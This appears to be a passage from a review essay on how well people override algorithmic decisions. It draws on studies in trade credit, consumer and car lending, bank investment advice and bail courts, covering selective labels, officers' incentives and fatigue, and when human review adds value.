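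The researchers had not registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare, which raises the risk that a pattern arose by chance. As a check, they used a machine-learning method that searches for such groups automatically. It picked out similar customers, but it looked for those on whom employees deviated most and did not test whether the deviations improved outcomes. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Employees in the control group could also deviate to some extent, so the trial compares more discretion with less, rather than a person with a machine acting alone.

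### Overriding a model that contradicts itself

Trade creditors may know a customer for years, but a loan evaluator who sees only an applicant's file needs some other sign that the model is wrong. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) looked for such signs in a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. Across four conditions, the researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons.

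Evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone, though the size of the gain varied between arrangements. This is unusual because in the meta-analyses by Vaccaro and her colleagues, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explained the gain in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it usually made sense. The improvement came from the relatively few cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes, often after noticing that the factors it highlighted contradicted one another.

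Suppose a model refuses a shopkeeper a loan, and the screen lists the main reasons as a high monthly income and an inability to afford small instalments. An evaluator who knows nothing about shops can see that one of these is probably wrong, and she can check the income in the file to find out which. If the screen showed only "refuse", she would have to decide from her general impression of the shopkeeper.

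According to Lu, showing evaluators the reasons did not substantially increase how often they disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their overrides more selective and more effective. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity improved while their threshold stayed roughly the same. The explanations that highlighted gendered words in biographies instead led to more overrides, with no improvement in their accuracy.

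Frequent disagreement made decisions worse. The same evaluator can help at first and then do harm. Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong. The evaluator overrides the 40 decisions that look most suspicious and is right about 30 of them, so mistakes fall from 100 to 80. She then overrides another 160 that look only slightly odd and is right about 40. She has now corrected 70 mistakes and made 130 new ones, which leaves 160 in total. The later overrides do harm because the model got most of the remaining files right.

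Wang and his co-authors also found that differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not better results. An evaluator who cares more than the model about how long an applicant has held a job will often disagree with it, but there is no reason to expect those disagreements to fall on the cases the model got wrong. This is a problem for the common idea that a person improves a system simply by bringing a different perspective.

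Lu said that wrongful rejections fell without a significant rise in wrongful approvals. This is good for applicants and is the pattern a bank would want from low-side overrides. But he gave no figures, and even a rise too small to be statistically significant could leave the lender worse off. If a default costs ten times what a sound loan earns, one extra wrongful approval cancels the profit from ten corrected rejections.

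### How much information an evaluator can use

An AI's explanations help an evaluator only if she has something to compare them with. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, tested this in a two-stage experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information evaluators had, whether they worked with the AI, and whether they saw its explanations.

Evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only a large amount of information or only explanations. When they had both, they significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine deciding alone. Lu and Zhang conclude that the combination made evaluators rethink the case. In their account, an explanation drew evaluators' attention to one feature of an applicant, and they connected it with overlooked features that could correct the machine's mistake.

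For example, a machine might refuse a woman a loan because her spending had suddenly doubled. An evaluator with little information about her could only accept or reject that reason. With a fuller file, the evaluator might notice that the woman had registered a business in the same month and was buying inventory. An evaluator with the full file but no explanation might never have looked at her spending.

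A lender can reduce defaults by approving fewer people, so a fall in the default rate does not prove that decisions improved. In this case, evaluators' predictions also became more accurate, which suggests that they were not just being stricter.

The rethinking also narrowed gender gaps, though this may not have helped women, because bias in lending can favour them. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, a non-experimental study of small loans, found in its 2022 data analysis that evaluators favoured women, partly out of preference and partly because of beliefs about who repays.

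In simulations in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022), removing either bias raised the company's profit, mainly because the company approved more borrowers who repaid, especially men. A narrower gender gap can therefore mean that fewer men are wrongly rejected.

### Replacing the underwriter

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending that compared an algorithm with human underwriters, the employees who decide whether to lend and on what terms. Loans underwritten by the algorithm earned 10.2 per cent more profit and had a 6.8 per cent lower default rate. If 100 in every 1,000 loans underwritten by humans defaulted, about 93 of the algorithm's would.

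This experiment tested replacing underwriters with an algorithm rather than letting them override it, so it cannot show how many of the algorithm's mistakes an underwriter would have caught, or how many of its correct decisions she would have reversed. An underwriter who, working alone, does worse than the algorithm could still improve its decisions if she overrode it rarely and well, as Wang's evaluators did.

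In the car-loan experiment, underwriters and the algorithm performed about equally well on low-risk, simple loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the algorithm's stayed relatively stable. Many lenders automate the easy cases and send the difficult ones to a person, as in the traffic-light process where an analyst decides the yellow files. If the car-loan results apply to these lenders, they are giving people the cases where people perform worst relative to the algorithm.

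As in the earlier example of the self-employed applicants, the lender needs to know that its underwriters do better than the algorithm on a given kind of case before handing such cases over to them. The algorithm's low confidence is not enough reason on its own.

Employees in the slider trial did best with the customers who were hardest to assess, which seems to contradict the car-loan results, but the two trials involved different kinds of difficulty. An opaque trade customer is hard for the model to assess because little about it is on record, whereas an employee may have spoken to its owner. A complex car loan may have plenty on record, such as the deposit, the loan length and the car's value, but these are hard to weigh together. A reasonable reading is that lenders should hand cases back to employees who have relevant information that the model lacks, rather than hand back cases that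 are simply complicated. That reading rests on two trials in different markets, and no trial has compared the two rules directly.

Incentives explain part of the underwriters' poor results. The algorithm's advantage was larger at underwriting thresholds with a high potential for agency conflict, which arises when an employee's interests differ from her employer's. Suppose a lender pays underwriters a bonus for each loan and allows larger loans to applicants above a certain score. An underwriter then has a reason to give applicants just below that score the benefit of the doubt. Allowing overrides only near the cut-off limits the damage each one can do, but it may also give underwriters discretion where they are most tempted to misuse it.

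An algorithm also outperformed loan officers in an experiment with a digital lender in Pakistan. Faizaan Kisat gave both the same applications with the borrowers' identities removed, and the algorithm's default rate was 17 per cent lower. When officers could see applicants' gender, they approved more women, which Kisat attributes to a preference for equity. Replacing these officers with the algorithm would reduce defaults but might also reduce approvals for women.

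### Investment advice with a banker's final say

Customers can ignore an adviser's recommendation, whereas a loan reviewer's decision takes effect directly. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank to study whether a banker improved an AI's advice and whether customers then followed it.

The advice was about personal loans that customers could invest in. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans from a lending platform, using seven facts about each, such as the borrower's income and the purpose of the loan. The network predicted defaults correctly 73 per cent of the time.

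Twenty-seven bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then with the AI's risk rating. They made the final decision on whether to recommend the investment, and could earn €10 for each of two randomly drawn recommendations that proved correct. The researchers withheld the AI's yes-or-no recommendation so that bankers would have to think about the rating.

The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30 per cent of cases. They were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice. With so few bankers, however, the results are compatible with anything from a loss in accuracy of about 8 points to a gain of about 2.

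On these averages, the bankers changed 30 of every 100 recommendations and lowered accuracy by 3 points, so they must have corrected about 13 or 14 mistakes and introduced 16 or 17. If the AI was right on 70 per cent of these loans, the bankers' catch rate was about 45 per cent and their false-override rate about 24 per cent. They had the same seven facts as the AI and never met the borrowers, so they had little basis for telling its mistakes from its correct answers.

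The researchers then approached customers in two branches. For each of ten loans, the 130 customers in the analysis each received €100 to invest or keep, and decided once without advice and again after receiving it. A lottery chose at least a tenth of the participants to be paid according to one of their decisions. One group received the AI's advice, and another received the advice of a banker working with the AI. For the second group, the researchers used the bankers' most common recommendation, which filtered out individual bankers' more unusual overrides.

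Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when a banker had been involved. The advice differed between the groups on some loans, but a similar gap appeared on the four loans where both groups received the same advice. Customers followed the advice on those loans 79 per cent of the time when it came from the banker and the AI, and 68 per cent of the time when it came from the AI alone.

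The bankers' involvement did not make the advice more accurate. With or without them, it was right about seven of the ten loans. The two versions disagreed on two loans, so the bankers had corrected one of the AI's mistakes and replaced one of its correct recommendations with a wrong one.

A third group received the same advice as the second but was told only that it came from a banker. These customers followed it about as often as the second group did, so the appeal did not seem to come from a belief that two advisers are better than one. An online follow-up experiment suggested that it came from emotional trust in the adviser rather than an expectation of greater accuracy.

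In this case, customers benefited from following the advice more often. Yang and colleagues estimate that payoffs were about 45 per cent higher with a banker involved, almost entirely because of the riskier loans. The estimate uses logarithms, which give great weight to near-total losses, so average earnings in euros may not have risen by as much.

The benefit depended on good advice. Suppose 100 customers each decide on ten loans, and a banker's involvement leads them to follow the advice in 155 more of those 1,000 decisions. If 70 per cent of the advice is right, and the extra uptake is the same for good and bad advice, about 108 decisions improve and 47 get worse. If only half the advice were right, the gains and losses would cancel out, and with worse advice the banker's involvement would make customers poorer. Yang and colleagues give a similar warning about unreliable AI. A bank could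 therefore increase customers' trust in a bad system by adding a reviewer who corrects nothing.

### Whose losses the trials counted

| Trial | What people could do | Who was affected | Main result | Whose welfare the results describe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costello and colleagues | Adjust the model's credit lines | Firms buying on credit | Fewer late payments among opaque private firms; worse credit risk where suppliers competed for a customer; more sales orders across all customers together | Suppliers |
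| Wang and colleagues | Disagree with the algorithm, with or without its reasons | Loan applicants | Fewer wrongful rejections, no significant rise in wrongful approvals | Lender and applicants |
| Lu and Zhang | Work with the machine, with more or less information | Applicants for very small loans | Fewer defaults and narrower gender gaps with full information and explanations | Lender and, in part, applicants |
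| Jansen and colleagues | Decide instead of the algorithm | Car buyers | Algorithm earned 10.2% more profit, with a 6.8% lower default rate | Lender |
| Yang and colleagues | Change the AI's advice before customers saw it | Bank customers who invest | No detectable change in accuracy; 15.5 points more uptake | Investors |

Most of these results measure the lender's welfare more fully than the borrower's. Fewer defaults are usually good for both, but data on late payments and profits do not show whether a borrower went without essentials to keep up with a loan. In the slider trial, total lending stayed about the same, so larger credit lines for some customers meant smaller ones for others. A sound firm whose supplier cut its line may have had to turn down orders, and that loss would not appear in the supplier's payment records.

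Both experiments were also too short to show long-term effects. Costello and her co-authors had two months of outcomes, long enough to see whether a trade customer pays an invoice late but too short to include a recession. Those months also cover only the period when the slider was new. Almost all the suppliers that received it departed further from the model in the first month. A year later, employees might have learned which of their hunches were reliable, or customers might have learned to press them for more credit. The German bankers spent about ten minutes on their ten loans, so the trial didn't test how attentive they would be after months of reviewing.

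Models have also changed since these experiments. The slider trial used a neural network introduced in 2017, and the savings bank's experiment took place in 2021. A newer model that could read customer emails and employees' notes might handle some of the opaque cases in which people helped, but it would still lack information that employees heard from customers and never wrote down.

Lenders' records cover longer periods and far more decisions than field experiments do. *The Value of Man in AI Man* uses them to compare officers' profits with those the AI's terms would have earned. Without random assignment, however, it is harder to tell whether higher profits reflect officers' good judgment or easier cases.

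## Records of loan officers' overrides

A lender's records cover far more overrides than any field experiment, and they show how real loans performed over months or years. But lenders see repayment only for applicants they approved, and officers choose which of the model's decisions to change. A lender that ignores either fact can mistake careless officers for careful ones.

### What repayment records leave out

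Missing outcomes like these are known as the selective labels problem, which also limited the experiment with Home Credit's applications. Suppose a model rejects 200 applicants and officers approve 50 of them. Of those 50, 45 repay and 5 default. The bank never learns whether the other 150 would have repaid. The table gives two possibilities.

| | Careful officers | Officers who choose at random |
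| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved and repaid | 45 | 45 |
| Approved and defaulted | 5 | 5 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 30 | 135 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 120 | 15 |
| Catch rate | 45 of 75 (60%) | 45 of 180 (25%) |
| False-override rate | 5 of 125 (4%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |

The bank's records are the same for the careful officers and the others, even though the careful officers found most of the applicants whom the model had wrongly rejected. The others did no better than chance, approving a quarter of the good applicants and a quarter of the bad ones.

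The bank can work out whether these low-side overrides made money, because it sees which loans were repaid and which defaulted. If a default costs ten times the interest on a sound loan, 45 repaid loans and 5 defaults leave the bank slightly worse off. But it can't tell how many sound applicants its officers missed. It also can't tell how many high-side overrides were mistakes, because refused applicants have no loans to repay.

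Officers' choices also distort comparisons. Only 10 per cent of the 50 loans made by overriding a rejection defaulted, because the careful officers had picked them. If the bank took that rate as a reason to lower its cut-off and approve all 200 applicants, 125 would default. A bank can also judge its officers too harshly. If 2 per cent of the loans that the model approved default, the officers' 10 per cent looks poor, but they were choosing from a much riskier group.

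Comparing reviewers can fill in some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a strict officer and a lenient one each receive 100 similar applicants by chance. The strict officer approves 60, of whom 3 default, and the lenient officer approves 80, of whom 7 default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, plus 20 more, then 4 of those 20 defaulted. The strict officer was probably refusing about 16 applicants who would have repaid.

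*Crowd, Lending, Machine, and Bias* (2020) applies this method, taken from Kleinberg and colleagues, to crowds of lenders with different tolerances for risk. Because loan requests did not reach the crowds at random, the study compares requests that were alike in amount, maximum interest rate, credit grade and length of credit history. It finds no sign that the more tolerant crowds saw different borrowers within those groups. The method still gives no information about applicants whom even the most lenient reviewer would refuse.

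### Who can override in German lending

A bank's records also depend on which employees can override the system. *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), the full report on HIIG's case study, describes how this works for German consumer loans of up to about one million euros. The researchers interviewed 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt advisers, lawyers and representatives of the financial regulator and of Schufa, a credit bureau.

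Front-desk staff, who meet the customer, have almost no power to override the traffic-light system. They can add a recommendation to a yellow file, but the risk analyst is free to ignore it. They must refuse a red file, and someone more senior reviews it only in exceptional cases. Staff rarely look up the credit score behind the colour, which the system shows only on request.

As a result, the adviser has the soft information, such as when the couple on parental leave will return to work, but the analyst makes the decision. The adviser can pass that information to the analyst in a recommendation on a yellow file, but it usually goes unused on a red one. A bank's records would therefore contain many human decisions on yellow files, where the system gave no clear answer to override, and few on red files, where the wrongful rejections are.

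*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, adds "special case handling" to the nine human roles that Crootof and her co-authors list. The interviews support the claim that rigid rules produce such cases. They don't show how often borrowers granted exceptions repay their loans, and Züger and colleagues warn that practices elsewhere in the industry may differ.

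### A Chinese lender that brought its officers back

Officers at a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, have much more freedom. *The Value of Man in AI Man* (Chen, Cheng, Dou and Shao, 2026) describes three ways the company has made decisions. Loan officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the AI has made recommendations and officers have made the final decision.

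The company brought people back for two reasons. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24 per cent, so the AI had less room to offset high risks by charging more. Competition was also pushing the company towards a broader range of small businesses, for which it needed more soft information.

The AI analyses more than 20,000 variables about each applicant and recommends approval or rejection. It suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term even when it recommends rejection. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer, who meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer decides whether to lend and on what terms, and must write down her reasons and anything new she learned.

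Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended rejecting 61 per cent of them. The override rate, meaning the share of all the AI's rejections that officers reversed, is unknown because Chinese privacy law stops the company from keeping data on applicants it refused.

According to the company, officers rarely refuse an applicant whom the AI approves. The applicants missing from the data are therefore mostly people whom both rejected, and the researchers argue that leaving them out does not affect a comparison between officers and AI. That is reasonable for comparing profits, but the share of the AI's wrong rejections that officers catch remains unknown, because the data omit the applicants whom both wrongly rejected.

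#### Comparing real profits with hypothetical ones

Officers lent more than the AI recommended, for longer and at lower rates. Their credit limits averaged about 162,000 yuan, compared with the AI's 127,000. Their average interest rate was 14.5 per cent instead of 18.2, and their average term was 25 months instead of 17.

The researchers estimated an officer's contribution by subtracting the profit a loan would have earned under the AI's terms from its actual profit. They defined profit as the present value of the borrower's payments minus the amount lent. In one example, an officer set a limit of 200,000 yuan at 13.8 per cent, and the borrower drew 100,000. The AI had recommended a limit of 100,000 at 15.8 per cent. The researchers assumed that with half the limit, the borrower would have drawn half as much. The actual loan earned 5,933 yuan and the hypothetical one 3,491, so the officer's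 contribution was 2,442 yuan, or 2.44 per cent of the amount drawn.

On average, officers added 0.21 per cent of the amount drawn to profit, with a standard deviation of about 6 per cent. On a loan of 100,000 yuan, the average gain was about 210 yuan, but gains or losses of several thousand were common. Officers increased profit on 57 per cent of loans and reduced it on 43 per cent, and the largest reductions were bigger than the largest increases.

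Much of the gain came from lending more. In the example, the AI's terms earned about 7 yuan per 100 lent, and the officer's terms earned about 6. Across all loans, the officers set limits 27 per cent higher than the AI's but earned only 9 per cent more profit. A company that could have lent the extra money to other borrowers at similar rates might have done better with the AI's terms.

The calculation also can't show whether officers were right to override a rejection. When the AI rejected an applicant, the researchers assumed that the company would lend the money to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate, and that this other borrower would repay exactly as the real one did. If an officer overrode the AI's rejection of a shopkeeper who then defaulted, the other borrower is assumed to default too, so the calculation doesn't credit the AI with spotting the risk.

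Chen and colleagues couldn't test the effect on defaults directly because the company lost its principal on very few loans, partly because of how it collects debts. China has no personal bankruptcy, and before suing, the company may contact a late payer's relatives and business associates to shame him into paying. A loan to a shopkeeper who borrowed too much and repaid under that pressure still counts as profitable, so the study leaves out the harm that larger loans may have done to borrowers.

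#### When officers added value

The researchers compared officers' contributions on loans with and without each circumstance in the table. The figures are the differences, in percentage points of the amount drawn.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Comment discussed business prospects | 14% | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
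| Comment mentioned family support | 13% | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Comment explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Employee who took the application worked in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer was behind on approvals that day | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
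| Borrower had loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requested documents the AI had processed | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 26% | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Officer approved the loan around a holiday | 5% | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

The first five rows measure soft information. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. An AI that saw only the rising debt might have rejected him. But the link between comments and profit may also arise because officers who want to lend far more than the AI recommends write more to justify it, and larger loans raise their measured contribution. When the researchers assumed that borrowers would have drawn the same amount as long as the AI's limit allowed it, only two of the five measures remained even marginally significant.

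A model may be able to use an officer's knowledge once she has written it down. *Managers versus Machines* trained algorithms to predict the final risk ratings that bank managers gave to companies, using financial data and recorded judgments such as the quality of a company's management. The best algorithm predicted the rating correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. This suggests that much of what looks like personal judgment follows a pattern. It doesn't show that the managers' ratings were good, since the algorithm predicted the ratings and not repayment.

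The next three rows concern officers' incentives. Officers contributed less on loans to borrowers from their own home province, which fits favouritism better than the idea that a shared province helps an officer learn more about a borrower. Because the company assigns applications at random, officers could not have sought these borrowers out. The company also displays officers' approvals in real time on a large screen in the meeting room, and officers who had fallen behind their targets made less profitable changes to the AI's terms.

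Chen and colleagues interpret the next two rows as algorithm aversion. One officer told them that with more than ten years' experience, "we have better judgement than the model". But a borrower with several loans is also a complicated case, and officers may do worse on such cases, as the underwriters did in the car-loan experiment, without distrusting the AI. An officer who asks for a bank statement again may have noticed something suspicious. The result for these repeat requests was no longer statistically significant when the researchers considered all the circumstances together.

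The last two rows measure fatigue. Officers contributed less during the hours when they approved the most loans (10 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 5 p.m.) and on working days next to public holidays.

Together, the twelve circumstances, the month, the borrower's industry and the individual officer explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in officers' contributions. A company could reduce favouritism and fatigue and still be unable to predict which overrides would make money.

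#### Judging officers on defaults

Before July 2024, the company did not explicitly consider loan quality when it appraised officers. On 1 July it introduced a rule that gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate of her loans from the previous 12 months.

Soft information was then more useful. The gain linked to family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79 points, and the loss linked to a shared home province shrank from 1.57 to 0.31. But officers who had fallen behind on approvals did even worse than before, perhaps because the rule still counted approvals. The losses at peak hours and those the researchers attribute to algorithm aversion also grew. Officers who were answerable for defaults may have put more effort into each file, trusted the AI less and tired sooner.

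The company had no comparison group, so the rule may not have caused these changes. At about the same time, the company separated the department that approves loans from the one that finds customers, and officers had also gained six months' experience with the AI. The study excludes loans with money still outstanding, which probably removed more loans from the second half of the year.

The rule may also have led officers to protect their records by refusing sound applicants, which the study could not detect.

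### Reviewers who change the price

An officer can also override a model by changing the price of a loan. *Second Opinions*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examines such changes at LendingClub, which ran the largest American platform for loans between individuals. LendingClub randomly selected some borrowers for verification, during which a person could review the algorithm's decision.

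The study compared borrowers with identical observable credit profiles and found that those who went through human verification paid significantly higher interest rates. The reviewers' changes to the rates also predicted default better than the AI's prediction alone. If the algorithm would have charged two borrowers 12 per cent, and a reviewer raised one borrower's rate to 14, that borrower was more likely to default.

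This may be because the reviewer noticed a risk that the algorithm missed, or because the higher rate made the loan harder to repay. On a three-year loan of $10,000, the increase from 12 to 14 per cent adds about $10 to each monthly payment. *Second Opinions* concludes that reviewers were better at detecting hidden risk. Random selection supports the finding that review raised rates, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right, because reviewers chose whose rate to raise and by how much.

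The paper attributes the changes to reviewers interpreting the same information differently, and possibly to caution when they were unsure about the AI. Such caution could lead a creditworthy borrower whom LendingClub happened to select to pay more than an identical borrower it did not select.

This evidence is about pricing, so it can't show whether people are good at overriding approvals and rejections. According to *FedIncome* (2026), a paper on estimating borrowers' incomes, LendingClub's public records cover more than $50 billion in loans from 2007 to 2018, but only funded loans. They therefore can't show whether rejected applicants would have defaulted or repaid.

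### Car loans when the pandemic began

A main argument for keeping human reviewers is that they can adapt when conditions change. Khoei (2025) tested this in *When Models Fail*, using American car loans made between 2018 and 2022. Models trained on earlier borrowers had no pandemic data, but a person could read that airlines were laying off staff and treat an airline worker's application more cautiously.

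Lenders that turn car loans into securities must report whether an automated system or a person underwrote each loan. At lenders that use both, the system approves the safest applications, rejects the riskiest and sends the rest to an analyst. The analyst doesn't see everything behind the system's assessment and makes her own decision. The study therefore compares human and automated underwriting, and does not cover people overriding particular decisions.

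Simply comparing automated decisions with analysts' decisions would be unfair, because analysts get the harder cases. Khoei found two lenders, Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies, where the chance of automated underwriting jumped at certain credit scores. At Nissan, it rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Borrowers with scores of 718 and 722 are nearly alike, so if, after the pandemic started, those just above 720 began to default more than those just below, automation is a plausible cause.

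Khoei found no significant difference in default between automated and human underwriting at these cut-offs for loans made before the pandemic. For loans made after the pandemic began, automated underwriting raised the probability of default relative to human underwriting by an estimated 3.6 percentage points within 12 months, 9.1 within 24 months and 14.3 within 36 months. The 12-month estimate is only borderline significant.

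The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. An effect of 14 percentage points is very large when only 2.7 per cent of all the loans near the cut-offs defaulted within 36 months. After the pandemic began, crossing a cut-off changed the type of underwriting for only about 6 in 100 loans, and the method attributes the whole difference in defaults to those loans. A gap of 0.8 points in default rates between borrowers above and below the cut-off therefore becomes an effect of about 14 points.

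Defaults near the cut-offs were also lower across the whole period than before the pandemic. The 36-month rate before the pandemic was 3.5 per cent just above the cut-offs and 4.8 per cent just below. Government payments and pauses on debt had helped many borrowers. The automated loans did worse than the human ones while default was becoming less common.

Khoei found no significant change in borrowers' incomes, the use of co-signers, or checks on income and employment. But automated loans became larger relative to the value of the car than human-underwritten loans, and carried higher interest rates. Khoei suggests that analysts reduced loan sizes because they knew government support had inflated credit scores, though the loan data can't confirm this motive. If Khoei is right, analysts may have protected lenders by lending less to each borrower, without being any better at choosing whom to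 approve.

Khoei acknowledges that higher interest rates could have caused some of the extra defaults. Lenders also use credit scores to set prices, so if Nissan or Volkswagen changed their loan terms at the same cut-offs during the pandemic, defaults could have diverged for reasons unrelated to who made the decision. Loan terms did not jump at the cut-offs before the pandemic, but that doesn't rule out a later change.

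In a second comparison, of about 4.5 million loans, the 36-month default rate at fully automated lenders rose by 2.6 percentage points after the pandemic began, relative to lenders that used both methods. The gap was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value. But the two groups had different customers from the start. Before the pandemic, 2.2 per cent of loans from fully automated lenders defaulted within 36 months, compared with 8.3 per cent at the others. Government support may have reduced defaults more at the lenders that started with more of them, which would make the fully automated lenders look worse even if their models had worked normally.

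These data cover only loans that lenders made. If analysts rejected more borrowers who would have repaid during the pandemic, human underwriting may have protected lenders while harming those borrowers.

The automated loans' disadvantage narrowed over the following three years, probably because lenders updated their models with new repayment data. This fits the idea that a reviewer is most useful before the model is updated. But lenders could not quickly hand more work to people when they needed to. Khoei estimates that lenders that used both methods moved only about 2.6 per cent of their loans from automated to manual underwriting. Their analysts were already busy and new ones take time to train, while the fully automated lenders had no analysts.

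## Records of overrides in courts, hiring, social services and hospitals

Lenders' records show that officers add value on some loans and lose it on others, but they contain little evidence about which officers are good at overriding. The evidence from bail courts is clearer. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and in many American courts the judge first sees an algorithm's recommendation. A released defendant may miss a court date or commit a new crime, but nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved, so the selective labels problem applies here too. However, some courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so researchers can compare judges who face similar defendants.

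### Judges who depart from bail recommendations

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm adds up points for facts such as a defendant's age and earlier convictions, and recommends detention for the riskiest 16 per cent. The judges overrode it in 18 per cent of cases. They released 54 per cent of the defendants it recommended detaining, and detained 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing.

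A judge may override because she is stricter than the people who set the algorithm's cut-off, or because she disagrees about which defendants are risky. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they estimated how many of the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have committed misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. The judge had detained some of those 80, so what they would have done if released could not be observed. The researchers estimated it by measuring how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges and extending the trend to a judge who released everyone with those scores.

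On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

The judges' choices also harmed people who were jailed unnecessarily. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct, but the researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 per cent if everyone had been released. Since the judges released 83 per cent of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9 per cent of those detained would have committed misconduct. The 9 per cent is rough because a small error in the 14.7 per cent estimate would change it a lot. For every 1,000 defendants, releasing everyone would have kept 170 more people out of jail but increased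 misconduct from about 132 cases to 147.

These judges had little chance to gather information of their own. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. A loan officer who interviews an applicant for half an hour may do better.

#### What set the better judges apart

Angelova and her co-authors separated the judges who were very likely to do worse than the algorithm from the rest. The weaker group raised misconduct by 3.5 points relative to the algorithm, while the stronger group lowered it by 1.5. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores and records. Experience, gender, race and political affiliation did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the stronger group, but this estimate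 is imprecise because there were only 62 judges.

The stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used facts that the algorithm ignores. The written report included the defendant's address, any telephone number, a description of the charges and any warnings from the court's pretrial staff. The weaker judges were much less likely than the stronger ones to release people from out of state or without a phone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct especially well. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or flagged with an aggravating factor, both of which did predict misconduct.

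The weaker judges also reacted to unrelated events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The stronger judges showed no detectable change. A loan officer who refuses sound applicants for a week after seeing a large default would make the same mistake.

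When releasing defendants, the weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to require money bail, which involves guessing what a defendant can afford. The stronger judges more often ordered supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones put far more on demographic factors such as race. Consistent with these answers, judges who were more accurate than the algorithm tended to produce smaller racial gaps in release.

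Luck explains only part of the differences between judges. Each judge's performance in the earlier half of her cases predicted her performance in the later half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise. But the figures for any one judge are too noisy to say with confidence that she belongs to the best 10 per cent.

### A trial that hid the recommendation

A court can also measure a recommendation's effect by withholding it from some cases. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges decide whether to release an arrested person on a signature alone or to demand cash bail. From 2017 to 2019, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the recommendation of a risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The table, calculated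 from the paper's counts, shows how often the judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation.

| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release on a signature | Cash bail | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail | Release on a signature | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Either | The opposite | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judges overrode about a quarter of the recommendations they saw. Without seeing them, they would have disagreed with 30 per cent, so seeing the tool's answer changed the outcome of only about 6 cases in 100.

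Random assignment also solves part of the selective labels problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 arrested people, of whom the same number would behave well if released. In the group with recommendations, the judge releases 600 people who then behave well, and in the other group 580. The judge must therefore have wrongly made 20 fewer people pay bail in the first group. Researchers can find this difference without knowing how many people wrongly paid bail in either group. They can count wrongful releases directly, since the released people who misbehaved are on record.

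Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake. Seeing the recommendation also didn't make the judges detectably more accurate when they departed from it.

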